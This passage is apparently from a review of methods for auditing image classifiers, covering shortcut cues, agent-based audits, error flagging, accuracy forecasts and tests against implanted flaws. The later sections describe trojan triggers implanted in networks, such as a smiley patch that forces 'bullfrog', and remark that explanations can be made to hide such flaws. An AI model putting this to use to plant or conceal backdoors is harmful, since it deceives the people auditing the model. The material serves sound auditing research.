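For 15 classes with core features, the classifier recognised an average of 86 out of 100 pictures generated from the class name alone and 88 out of 100 generated from DEXTER's words. For 15 classes with spurious features, the averages were 43 and 63. This larger difference is consistent with the classifier relying on surroundings that are missing from pictures generated from the name alone. However, the results varied so much from class to class that the difference of 20 is uncertain.

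Carnemolla and colleagues also tested the reports by adding the most prominent cue from each one to the image prompt. The classifier's activation rose, so the language model had not simply invented the cues.

In another experiment they used DEXTER's words to sort the pictures of two standard benchmarks into groups, then retrained the classifiers to do well on the worst group. With standard training, worst-group accuracy was 62.6 per cent on Waterbirds and 47.7 per cent on the blond-hair task. Retraining with DEXTER's groups raised it to 90.5 and 91.3 per cent. Retraining with the true groups gave 89.9 and 90.0 per cent, so grouping by DEXTER's words was about as useful as grouping by human labels. The sorting and retraining used the benchmarks' pictures, so the researchers' description of the method as data-free applies only to finding the words.

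Agents still require a lot of resources to search a whole network. *AnyBottle* (2026) points out that running MAIA on the thousands of features in a sparse autoencoder is impractical, but becomes practical once a less demanding method has reduced them to a handful. An auditor could similarly narrow the search to critical filters, then use an agent to test only the names that matter for the decision.

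### When the edit misleads

An image editor may change more than the auditor asked for. If it also brightens the lungs while erasing a pen mark, the auditor may attribute the effect of the brightness to the ink. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026), which uses recent editors such as FLUX.2 and Gemini Image, includes an automatic check for this. Software outlines the region that the edit should affect, and the edit passes only if the image changes enough inside the outline and very little outside it. This works for a pen mark or a wing patch, but it cannot detect a smudge inside the outline. It also does not suit a cue such as contrast, because a correct edit alters the whole picture.

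Even a clean edit can change several properties at once. Tariq and colleagues corrected the blackbird's misclassification either by recolouring its wing patch or by pasting in a red patch from another bird. Pasting also changes the texture and outline, so recolouring is the better test of whether colour matters. Edits to a network's activations can have the same problem. Kim and colleagues found that an earlier method, which learned its concepts from example pictures, explained the classification of a green apple partly by "grass", although the picture contained no grass. Pictures chosen to illustrate "green" often contain grass, so the method had mixed the two concepts. With directions calculated from text, the explanation included "green" instead.

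Biases in the image generator can also hide a cue. Li and colleagues found that their generator almost always drew a man when asked for "a person wearing a tie". An agent that tests a tie detector with such pictures will get uniformly high scores and may never discover that the detector depends on the wearer being a man. When the researchers varied the share of men, SAIA found the cue every time but needed more rounds when men were common. In another test, they blanked out half of the prompts so that the generator drew unrelated pictures, and SAIA detected the problem in 80 per cent of trials.

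An agent can test only cues that it thinks of and can describe, and that the image generator can draw. SAIA's instructions suggest looking at settings, demographics, lighting, angle and image quality, but it did worse on models with unlikely preferences, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly when a man wears the apron. Li and colleagues suspect that the language model's expectations narrowed the search. SAIA used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and an agent built on one of today's far stronger models would probably propose more cues and design better experiments. It would still have trouble with a slight difference in sharpness between two X-ray machines if nobody had told it that there were two.

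The instructions also tell the agent to reveal the classifier's biases, which assumes that it has some. All 130 models in the benchmark had a bias, so the results do not show how often SAIA would report one in a classifier that has none.

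## From a known weakness to a forecast of failures

An auditor who has confirmed that the X-ray classifier relies on pen marks still has to predict what will go wrong at the next hospital. The hospital may want to know which X-rays the classifier will get wrong, which groups of patients will suffer most, or how accurate it will be overall. These forecasts need different information, and an auditor can get one right and another badly wrong. For example, a correct forecast of 79 per cent accuracy does not identify which patients will be misdiagnosed.

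### Flagging single images by their filters

Tariq and Zia (2025), in *Leveraging counterfactual concepts for debugging and improving CNN model performance*, used minimum correct filters to warn of errors in individual predictions. They used the VGG-16 bird classifier and the filter-finding method described earlier. If the classifier predicts "red-winged blackbird" without using the filters it normally uses for that species, the prediction is suspect. The test has four steps.

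1. For each species, collect the minimum correct filters from the training pictures that the classifier labels correctly with a probability of at least 90 per cent.
2. Keep the filters that occur often enough. In two of the three versions, a filter must occur at least 15 per cent as often as the most common filter for that species.
3. Find the minimum correct filters for a new picture and measure how well they match the typical filters of the predicted species.
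4. Flag the prediction if the match is below a cut-off. Two versions use the average match for training pictures as the cut-off, and never flag a prediction with a probability above 90 per cent.

One measure of the match is recall, the share of the species' typical filters that the new picture also uses. Another is the F1 score, which also takes into account how many of the picture's own filters are typical of the species. The classifier made 1,769 errors on the test set. (The paper gives 5,764 test pictures, but its error count and accuracy fit the full set of 5,794, which the last two columns assume.)

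| Version of the test | Errors flagged | Correct predictions flagged | Flags that are right | Error rate among unflagged pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 541 (31%) | 256 | 68% | 24.6% |
| F1 score | 680 (38%) | 370 | 65% | 23.0% |
| Recall below 0.3, confident predictions included | 653 (37%) | 369 | 64% | 23.4% |

The first version flags 797 pictures, and 541 of them (68 per cent) are errors. Random flags would be right about 30.5 per cent of the time, which is the error rate for the whole test set, so the test does better than chance. But 1,228 of the 4,997 unflagged pictures are also errors, a rate of 24.6 per cent. A perfect test with 797 flags would reduce that rate to 19.5 per cent, so this one achieves a little over half of the possible improvement. The F1 version adds 253 flags, of which 55 per cent are right.

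It is hard to say how much of this comes from the filters. The cut-off is an average, so matches below it are common even among the training pictures, 99 per cent of which the classifier gets right. The rule that exempts confident predictions may therefore determine much of what gets flagged. Flagging the 797 pictures with the lowest probabilities and counting the errors among them would test this, but Tariq and Zia report no such comparison. The third version ignores the probability and is still right for 64 per cent of its flags, so the match does carry information. That information may largely overlap with the probability, however, because a picture that barely activates a species' usual filters will also tend to get a low probability.

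Tariq and Zia attribute the missed errors to overfitting, meaning that the classifier learned peculiarities of its training pictures. Its accuracy was 99.0 per cent on those pictures and 69.5 per cent on the test set, and they conclude that the filters behind confident test predictions do not match the filters collected in training well. This explains the false alarms better than the missed errors, because a poor match produces flags, while errors are missed when the match is good or the prediction is confident.

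The method missed some errors because of the exemption for confident predictions. When the classifier mistook the blackbird for a myrtle warbler, it assigned that answer a probability of 92 per cent, so the first two versions would have accepted it without checking its filters. The method may have missed other errors because of how it finds filters. With the same settings, the filters it kept for "red-winged blackbird" produced that answer for almost any picture. If it selects roughly the same filters for a species whatever the picture shows, a wrong prediction will also match the species' typical filters.

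### What confidence already achieves

The standard way to flag likely errors is to set a minimum confidence, the probability the classifier gives to its predicted class. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared this rule with methods from several research fields that had seldom been tested against one another. Their test data included tissue slides, wildlife photographs, digitally corrupted pictures and classes absent from training. A method that makes the classifier worse can look good at flagging if the extra errors are easy to spot, so they measured the error rate among the accepted pictures, averaged over all cut-offs. Plain confidence was the best method overall. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found that none of the more advanced scores it tested consistently beat confidence across a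 wide range of medical datasets.

A more recent experiment tests an idea close to filter agreement. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and measured how far each test picture's 512 pooled activations lay from the average for its predicted class. This distance flagged errors with an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.92 for confidence. The AUC is the probability that a random error looks more suspicious than a random correct prediction. Combining the distance with confidence and entropy, which measures how widely the classifier spreads its probability over the classes, gave an AUC of 0.88, so adding the distance made the flags worse.

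Entropy alone did well in the same experiment. A cut-off chosen on 1,000 labelled pictures accepted 85 per cent of the test pictures. The error rate among these was 2.1 per cent, compared with 7.1 per cent for the whole test set. Telling ten broad classes apart is much easier than telling 200 bird species apart, so these figures are weak evidence of how well entropy would do on the birds. Gogulapati trained only one network and tested it only on pictures from the original source.

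Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, explain why measures of this kind add so little. Training pushes a network to arrange its activations so that the final layer can tell the classes apart. The network therefore already has low confidence when a picture is far from its predicted class in the directions that separate the classes. In their experiments on a vision transformer, comparing a picture with its predicted class instead of with all training pictures improved error detection by 5.6 points when they used distance alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined distance with confidence. The filter test of Tariq and Zia also compares each picture with its predicted class, so the lack of a comparison between their test and confidence is a serious gap.

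Something useful is left over. Shin and Kim remove the 512 directions in which the activations of correctly classified training pictures vary most, then measure the distance from a new picture to its 100th nearest neighbour in the predicted class. They convert this distance and the confidence into percentiles $s_r$ and $s_m$, both higher for more typical pictures, and combine them as

$$S = w \ln s_m + (1-w) \ln s_r$$

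with the weight $w$ set on ordinary validation pictures. The combination matched or improved on confidence in 382 of 385 comparisons under distribution shift. The gains were largest for naturally difficult photographs and for networks whose confidence was a poor guide to begin with. They can be tiny, however. In one comparison of two versions of the same network, the gains were 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points.

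A person cannot tell from these distances what is wrong with a picture. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (Nguyen, Li and Peng, 2025) introduces ORCA, a method meant to give a reason along with the flag. ORCA lists visual concepts for each class, such as "humps on back" for a camel, and uses CLIP to score how well every concept fits the picture. If each class has ten concepts, ORCA takes the ten that fit best overall. It treats the prediction as safe if they all belong to one class and doubtful if they come from several. The version in the table gives more weight to the concepts at the top of the ranking. The baseline averages the concept scores for each class and uses ordinary confidence.

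| Pictures | AUC, confidence | AUC, ORCA | Errors accepted, confidence | Errors accepted, ORCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.890 | 59% | 53% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.825 | 0.834 | 67% | 67% |
| ImageNet | 0.808 | 0.809 | 71% | 72% |
| Satellite images, EuroSAT | 0.739 | 0.776 | 78% | 71% |
| Satellite images, RESISC45 | 0.775 | 0.782 | 82% | 77% |

The last two columns show how many errors are accepted when the cut-off accepts 95 per cent of the correct predictions. ORCA helps most on satellite images and makes almost no difference on ImageNet. With either method, more than half of the errors are accepted on every dataset. The reasons may still be useful. In one example, CLIP mistook a ship beside a road for a car, and the best-fitting concepts included "road vehicle" and "four wheels". From that list, someone could guess that the road caused the mistake.

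Errors caused by a shortcut are hard for most of these tests to detect. If a healthy patient's X-ray has pen marks on it, the classifier may label it "disease" with high confidence, using the filters it normally uses for diseased patients, so neither its confidence nor its filters would look unusual. The tests also require the image itself. A hospital can use them to help decide which X-rays a doctor should check, but not to predict, before the first patient arrives, how many will need checking.

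### Which groups will suffer

Knowing the shortcut is more useful for a forecast about groups, because the auditor can use it to divide the patients. The auditor still needs the classifier's accuracy for each group. The spurious score measures only how often adding ink changes an answer, so the auditor needs labelled X-rays without marks to measure how often the classifier is right when there is no ink. These are scarce if nearly all the films have marks. In the earlier example, only 50 of 1,000 test X-rays lacked the cue. The classifier was right on 30 of them, or 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 46 to 72 per cent.

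To calculate overall accuracy with the group-weighted formula, the auditor also needs to know how common the cue is at the new hospital. If half of the films there have marks, uncertainty about accuracy on unmarked films alone gives a forecast of 72 to 85 per cent. If the auditor knows the group accuracies exactly but can only say that between 20 and 80 per cent of films are marked, the forecast ranges from 68 to 90 per cent. Asking the new hospital how many of its films are marked could narrow the second range more than any further work on the filters.

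Even knowing the share of marked films may not be enough to predict a classifier's accuracy, because the link between the marks and the disease can change while the share stays the same. Suppose a classifier is right on 95 per cent of the films where the marks point to the correct answer, meaning marked films of ill patients and unmarked films of healthy ones, and on 30 per cent of the others. The table shows its accuracy at three invented hospitals where half the patients are ill.

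| Hospital | Ill patients with marks | Healthy patients with marks | All films with marks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 10% | 50% | 88.5% |
| Second | 50% | 50% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Third | 10% | 90% | 50% | 36.5% |

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, used a similar arrangement with real X-rays from two collections. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart, with 90 per cent of the ill patients coming from one collection in the training set and from the other in the test set. Each collection supplied half of the X-rays in both sets, so counting the X-rays from each would not have revealed this change. The average AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.93 for networks trained and tested on data in which illness was not linked to the collection.

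In a second task, the networks had to detect pneumonia, and the cue was whether the X-ray beam had passed through the patient from the front or the back. Reversing the link between cue and disease lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.20. An AUC below 0.5 means the networks usually ranked healthy patients above ill ones. Both reversals are far more extreme than most hospitals would see, but they show that an auditor has to check which patients have the cue as well as how many.

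### Accuracy at a new site from unlabelled pictures

Some methods forecast overall accuracy without any explanation of how the classifier works. They need pictures from the new site but no labels, so a hospital could supply X-rays before any doctor has read them.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose average thresholded confidence. Write $s(x)$ for the classifier's confidence on picture $x$, or for another score that is higher when the classifier is surer. The method first uses labelled pictures from the original source to find a threshold $t$ such that the share of pictures below it equals the classifier's error rate. The forecast for the new site is the share of its pictures below the same threshold:

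$$\Pr_{\text{old}}[s(x) < t] = \text{error}_{\text{old}}, \qquad \text{forecast error}_{\text{new}} = \Pr_{\text{new}}[s(x) < t]$$

If the X-ray classifier makes 39 mistakes on 1,000 test films, the threshold is set so that its confidence is below it on 39 of the 1,000 films. If its confidence is below that threshold on 210 of 1,000 unlabelled films from the second hospital, its forecast accuracy there is 79 per cent.

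On naturally shifted versions of ImageNet, the best variant of the method was off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 points for averaging the classifier's confidence. The method did much worse when the new pictures showed unfamiliar kinds of a familiar class, such as dog breeds missing from the training data. Across four datasets of this type, its average error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points, although the other methods Garg and colleagues tested did even worse.

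They also proved that, in a simple model with a shortcut, the forecast stays correct as the shortcut becomes more or less reliable. For example, suppose the strength of the proper evidence varies evenly between 1 and 9, and a cue adds 3 when it points to the right answer and subtracts 3 when it points to the wrong one. The classifier is wrong if the total is negative, and its confidence depends on how far the total is from zero. When the cue is misleading, the classifier is wrong for evidence between 1 and 3, a quarter of the range. The totals that lie within a threshold of 1 from zero come from evidence between 2 and 4, so the forecast error rate is also a quarter. When the cue is helpful, the total is at least 4, so the classifier makes no errors and no picture falls below the threshold. The forecast is therefore right however often the cue misleads.

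The model classifies half of the pictures below the threshold correctly, and these have evidence between 3 and 4. It makes an equal number of confident errors above the threshold, on pictures with evidence between 1 and 2. The two groups cancel out in the error count, so a method can forecast the number of errors exactly and still be a poor guide to which pictures the model gets wrong.

The balance no longer holds if the proper evidence becomes weaker, perhaps because the new hospital sees patients at an earlier stage of disease. If the evidence never exceeds 3, the classifier is wrong on every picture with a misleading cue, but only half of these fall below the threshold, so the forecast is too optimistic. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that no method can forecast accuracy from unlabelled pictures under every kind of shift, because the same new pictures can be compatible with different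 correct labels, and so with different accuracies. Every such forecast therefore depends on an assumption about what has changed.

### Networks that agree with one another

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, do not need labels from the new site to find the straight line that often relates new accuracy to old. They noticed that the agreement between pairs of networks, meaning the share of pictures on which both give the same answer, tends to lie on almost the same line. Measuring agreement takes no labels. If $\Phi^{-1}$ is the rescaling that spreads out values near 0 and 100 per cent, the method fits $a$ and $b$ to the agreements and uses them for the accuracies:

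$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement}_{\text{new}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement}_{\text{old}}) + b$$

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_{\text{new}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_{\text{old}}) + b$$

For satellite images from later years and other regions, the agreements gave $a = 0.954$ and $b = -0.121$. With these values, a network with 60 per cent accuracy on the old images has a forecast accuracy of 54.8 per cent on the new ones, compared with 53.1 per cent from the line fitted to the true accuracies.

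A developer with one classifier can save copies of it during training and compare them. This approach gave average errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points in two tests. A refined version of the method also uses each network's agreement with the others. The table compares this version with average thresholded confidence. $R^2$ measures how closely the agreements follow a line, and is 1 for a perfect fit.

| New pictures | $R^2$ for agreement | Average error, agreement method | Average error, thresholded confidence |
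|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, re-collected | 0.99 | 2.1 points | 1.1 points |
| Satellite images | 0.99 | 1.3 points | 1.5 points |
| Wildlife, new cameras | 0.42 | 5.0 points | 12.1 points |
| Tissue slides, new hospital | 0.23 | 5.5 points | 11.9 points |

Both methods do well in the first two rows and much worse in the others. The agreement method has the advantage that the developer can see the poor fit without labels, which is a warning not to trust the forecast. But the method relies on a regularity that has been observed but not proved, and the matching lines appeared only for neural networks, not for older kinds of classifier. If Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues are right that accuracy on the line disappears when a shift exposes a shortcut, the method will tend to fail in the cases that most worry an auditor.

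Neither method identifies which patients the errors will affect. If forecast accuracy is 79 per cent, the classifier might do somewhat worse on everyone or fail on most unmarked films, and a hospital would respond to these differently. An auditor who knows about the pen marks could count how many of the same unlabelled films have them, then calculate a second forecast from the group accuracies. This assumes that only the marks have changed. If the second forecast is 90 per cent and thresholded confidence gives 75, something else is probably different at the new hospital, or one of the methods has failed.

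Garg and colleagues' experiments do not show how much such knowledge would improve a forecast. One method in the experiments can use a description of what has changed, but the researchers had none, so they divided the pictures by the classifier's confidence instead.

### Whether measured reliance predicts accuracy

A simpler route for an auditor would be to measure what a network relies on and use that to predict how well it will cope with new pictures. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested this on 48 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, which differed in their training but not their architecture. One measurement was shape bias, which is how often a network's correct answers follow shape rather than texture when the two point to different classes, as in a picture of a bear with the surface of a clock. People follow the shape 96 per cent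 of the time. Other measurements covered the network's use of fine and coarse detail, and the range of detail in which added noise disrupts recognition.

They compared these measurements with accuracy on ordinary, corrupted and naturally difficult pictures, on sketches and other artistic versions, and on pictures deliberately altered to fool the network. No single measurement predicted accuracy on all of them. Networks that relied more on shape, as people do, did worse on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Networks that could use very fine detail, which means little to people, tended to do better on everything except the deliberately altered pictures, though the benefit levelled off or reversed beyond a certain point.

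Some relations also depended on the networks' training. Networks trained on deliberately altered pictures performed best on sketches when they gave shape and texture about equal weight. Among the other networks, performance on sketches rose moderately with reliance on shape. An auditor who studied only one group would have inferred the wrong rule for the other. Earlier studies reported clearer relations, but Gavrikov and Keuper point out that many of them mixed architectures or used only one kind of test.

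Reliance on texture or fine detail is a broad tendency, and the study does not show that knowing about a specific shortcut is equally uninformative. If a classifier relies on pen marks and the new hospital's images have none, we have a direct reason to expect errors. But the size of the effect can still be hard to predict, as SAIA's differing results on generated pictures and real photographs showed.

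Heatmaps did no better in the X-ray experiments of Viviano and colleagues, who tried several ways of training networks to ignore everything outside the region that matters for the diagnosis. They then measured how much the heatmaps overlapped with that region, on a scale from 0 to 1. Overlap and AUC should have risen together if heatmaps were a good guide to performance under shift. In the pneumonia task with the reversed link, ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.20 and an overlap of 0.10. One method raised the AUC to 0.68, but the overlap fell to 0.08. Another raised the overlap to 0.17 but the AUC only to 0.49, which is no better than guessing.

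The researchers suggest that a cue may not have its own location. A network can also learn a pattern inside the lungs that resembles something outside them, and respond to both. The medical datasets they tested were all small and had severe shifts. They got a different result with artificial pictures, where the task was to count crosses and the cue was a small box in a bottom corner. The networks whose heatmaps overlapped most with the crosses also did best when the box changed sides.

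## Whether audits find flaws that nobody suspected

Some researchers measure how often audits succeed by implanting a flaw in a network and giving it to auditors without revealing the flaw. The detection rate is the share of flawed networks that the auditors flag.

The test also needs clean networks, because an auditor who flags every network will catch every flaw. Suppose an auditor inspects 20 flawed and 20 clean networks and flags 15 of the flawed ones and 12 of the clean ones. The auditor has caught 75 per cent of the flawed networks. But only 15 of the 27 flagged networks, or 56 per cent, have a flaw, compared with 50 per cent of all the networks inspected.

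### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

Adebayo and colleagues ran the most direct test of this kind in the study that introduced the spurious score. Their networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays or told ten dog breeds apart. The flawed networks relied on a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background.

The researchers scored how alike two heatmaps look, with 1 meaning identical. They treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

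- **Known cue.** They compared a flawed network's heatmap for a picture containing the cue with an ideal heatmap that marks only the cue. A high value is good.
- **Unknown cue.** They compared the heatmaps of flawed and clean networks for pictures without the cue. A high value is bad, because an auditor would see nothing unusual.
- **False alarm.** They compared a clean network's heatmap for a picture containing the cue with the same ideal heatmap. A high value is bad, because the heatmap marks a cue that the network does not use.

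The table gives the range across four heatmap methods.

| Measure and cue | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue, tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Known cue, blur | 0.13–0.21 | 0.13–0.31 | 0.29–0.35 |
| Unknown cue, tag | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |
| False alarm, tag | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |

The heatmaps of flawed networks marked the tag fairly well and the blur poorly. Another table, in the paper's appendix, seems to report the same measure and gives values of 0.49 to 0.92 for blur on the hand X-rays, so the size of this gap is uncertain. The heatmaps of clean networks also marked the tag. For dogs, the simplest method scored 0.76 on clean networks and 0.71 on flawed ones, so an auditor who saw a highlighted tag could not have told which kind of network produced the heatmap.

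The unknown-cue figures are harder to interpret. Three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39 on the hand X-rays, which counts as weak similarity, so the heatmaps of flawed and clean networks did look different. This is only limited evidence in the methods' favour, because two clean networks may also produce different heatmaps, and a difference in an image without a tag gives the auditor no reason to suspect tags. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods could not reveal an unknown cue. Their later experiment with people supports this better than the similarity scores do.

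They also tested concept activation vectors. To build one, the auditor collects pictures with and without a concept and trains a simple classifier to separate the network's activations for the two sets. The weights of this classifier form a vector $v$. If $S_c(a)$ is the score of class $c$ for activations $a$, the class's sensitivity to the concept is

$$\nabla_a S_c(a) \cdot v$$

which is positive if moving the activations towards the concept raises the score. When the researchers supplied the tag or the stripes as a concept, this method detected the flaw, and it raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. It missed the blur even when they supplied it.

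For the hand X-rays, they also chose six regions that a radiologist would examine to judge bone age. Sensitivity to these regions did not differ detectably between flawed and clean networks. A medical expert might well choose exactly these six concepts, and an audit limited to them would have missed the tag.

The remaining method, influence functions, estimates how much each training picture affected the network's error on a given picture. When the researchers gave a flawed network a picture with a cue, more of the top-ranked training pictures had the cue as well. To find the flaw this way, an auditor would have to choose a picture with the cue and notice that the results shared it. A standard quality check measures the share of top-ranked training pictures that belong to the same class as the test picture. This share was higher for flawed networks than for clean ones, which made the flawed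 networks look healthier.

Software that proposes its own concepts might remove the need to guess. Adebayo and colleagues tried a method that cuts pictures into segments and treats the segments as candidate concepts. It isolated the tag in only 25 per cent of the examples and did not work for stripes and blur.

### What 200 people recommended

The researchers then asked 200 people to assess dog-breed classifiers and rate how likely they would be to recommend using them, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They randomly chose which people learned about the possible cues. The table shows the median answers.

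| Explanation shown | Clean network, cues undisclosed | Flawed network, cues undisclosed | Clean network, cues disclosed | Flawed network, cues disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation vectors | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None, predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

When the researchers did not disclose the cues, the median rating for flawed networks was 3 with any explanation and 4 with none. The explanations seem to have made people more cautious, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and none of the explanations led people to reject a flawed network. People who saw influential training pictures also gave clean networks a 3, so their caution was not a response to the flaw.

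Telling people about the cues led them to reject flawed networks only if they saw concept activation vectors, for which the median was 2. It did not change the medians for heatmaps. An auditor who already suspects a tag can also paste one onto some pictures and see whether the predictions change, so the explanations helped most where a simpler test was available.

Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, so they can hide real differences. The study also gives only indirect evidence about the expert users Tariq and colleagues had in mind, because 99 of the 200 participants had little or no familiarity with machine learning.

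### A signal that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object that these similarity measures are hard to interpret and cannot be used to compare different kinds of explanation. In one of their tests, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-cue measure, while perfect heatmaps scored 1.000.

The Explainer Divergence Score is a proposed measure that replaces the person judging explanations with a second classifier. For each cue, the researchers trained 100 flawed and 100 clean networks and computed explanations of their predictions. The second classifier learned from 70 networks of each kind to recognise explanations from flawed networks, then judged explanations from the other 30 of each kind. The score is its accuracy on this test, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

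The idea comes from information theory. If the second classifier is as good as possible, its average error $\ell$, measured in bits, is

$$\ell = 1 - D_{JS}(P_{\text{flawed}}, P_{\text{clean}})$$

where $D_{JS}$, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of explanations are. If they are indistinguishable, the divergence is 0 and the error is one bit, the same as for a coin toss. If they never overlap, the divergence is 1 and the error is 0. Real classifiers usually fall short of this ideal, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

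The experiments used artificial pictures of flat or three-dimensional shapes, with a small square, a stripe or random noise as the cue.

| Pictures and cue | Heatmaps | Influential training pictures | Extracted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Flat shapes, stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Flat shapes, noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3D shapes, square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
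| 3D shapes, stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3D shapes, noise | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

All the scores are above 0.5. For three-dimensional shapes, heatmaps revealed the flaw at least 98 per cent of the time, even on pictures that had no cue and belonged to other classes. Cardozo and colleagues say that a person would see no obvious sign of the flaw in these heatmaps.

The result shows that an unknown cue can leave traces in explanations, but not that an auditor could find them. The second classifier learned from 140 networks labelled as flawed or clean, and the flaw involved the same cue that it later had to detect. Only someone who already knew the cue could build that training set. To show that the method can find unsuspected flaws, the researchers would have to train the second classifier on some cues, such as squares and stripes, and test whether it detects a different one, such as noise.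 Results on simple shapes also may not carry over to photographs or X-rays.

*Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) compared abnormally trained networks with normal ones on photographs. The methods tested detected starkly abnormal networks but were less reliable in subtler cases, and they often failed to identify the pictures that caused the abnormal behaviour, such as those containing a shortcut cue. The published data cover 24 abnormal and 12 normal networks and a sample of 50 ImageNet pictures.

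Several normal networks are necessary because their explanations can differ for legitimate reasons. Suppose two signs of arthritis nearly always appear together on X-rays. One accurate network may rely mainly on the first sign and another mainly on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves in the proof checker Lean that no ranking of features can then be faithful to each network, stable across networks and complete. A ranking that is faithful to both networks has to reverse the order of the two signs between them, while a stable ranking must either be wrong about one network or leave the signs unranked. An auditor who compares a suspect network with only one normal network could therefore mistake a harmless difference for a flaw.

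### Heatmaps with the cue in plain view

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) implanted 12 flaws in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Researchers call such a flaw a trojan and the feature that sets it off a trigger.

| Type of trigger | Number | Example | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the picture | 4 | a smiley face leads to "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
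| Style applied to the whole picture | 4 | a jaguar-like style leads to "vizsla", a dog breed | 82–100% |
| Ordinary object in the scene | 4 | a fork leads to "cicada" | 31–43% |

Accuracy on normal pictures fell by 2.9 percentage points, so a developer with no earlier version to compare would probably not have noticed anything.

The researchers first tested 16 heatmap methods on an easy task. They gave each method pictures that contained a trigger patch and measured how well its heatmap matched the patch's location. They compared the methods with an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture and uses no information about the network. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Occlusion covers one region of the picture at a time and records how much the class score falls. Five other methods did modestly better than the edge detector on average.

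The comparison is somewhat strict because it scores every pixel. A heatmap that marked only the eyes of the smiley face would score poorly, although a person might still notice the face. A method that uses information from inside the network should still have a large advantage over one that does not.

Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, used a test closer to what an auditor needs. They implanted triggers in 36 networks, restored the original pixels in the region that each heatmap marked, and checked whether the network returned to the right answer. When the trigger was a small square in the corner, restoring the pixels marked by each of seven heatmap methods corrected VGG-16's answer for 63 to 98 per cent of pictures. When the square was three times as wide, the range was 24 to 64 per cent. Only one of the methods could uncover a whole trigger region.

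Occlusion was unreliable in this experiment. When the large square appeared at random positions, occlusion restored the right answer for only 9 per cent of pictures, the lowest result of the seven. Casper and colleagues themselves warn that occlusion has trouble with very small features, very large features and combinations of features. An auditor who does not know the cue's size therefore cannot choose the right heatmap method in advance.

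Randomization checks help explain why a heatmap can resemble an edge detector's output. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2018 study also led by Adebayo, compared heatmaps from trained networks with those from networks that had learned nothing useful. One check replaces the learned weights with random numbers, and another trains a network on randomly assigned labels. If the heatmap stays the same, it cannot depend on what the trained network learned about the classes. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that many methods failed by producing identical heatmaps for trained and randomized networks.

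Guided backpropagation, one of the four heatmap methods in the tag experiment, belongs to a family of methods that later studies found insensitive to the weights in a network's upper layers. It works backwards through the network and passes on only positive signals, which produces sharp pictures of prominent shapes. On the hand X-rays, it had the best known-cue score for the tag, 0.81, but also the highest false-alarm score, 0.61. A method that highlights any prominent object will mark a tag whether or not the network relies on it. Passing a randomization check rules out this failure, but a heatmap that depends on the network's weights can still mark the wrong evidence.

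Tan and colleagues added a more recent test for false alarms. They trained a network to classify shapes, then put a bright pixel in the corner of the test pictures of one class. The network could not have learned the pixel as a cue, yet several popular explanation methods shifted some emphasis to it. The researchers treat this as an error in the explanations because they assume the pixel did not affect the predictions. If it changed the class scores slightly, marking it would have been partly correct. Their proposed fix reduced the problem by an average of only 1.8 per cent on artificial data.

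All of these tests assume an honest developer, and a dishonest one can deliberately make a flawed network's explanations look clean.

### Generating the trigger from the network

An auditor with no pictures of the trigger can try to generate one. Methods for doing this start from a class, such as "cicada", and search for an image or patch that makes the network predict that class. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods and two new ones. For each flaw and method, they showed people ten generated images and asked them to choose the trigger from eight options. They surveyed 100 people per method and another 100 who saw the images from all nine methods.

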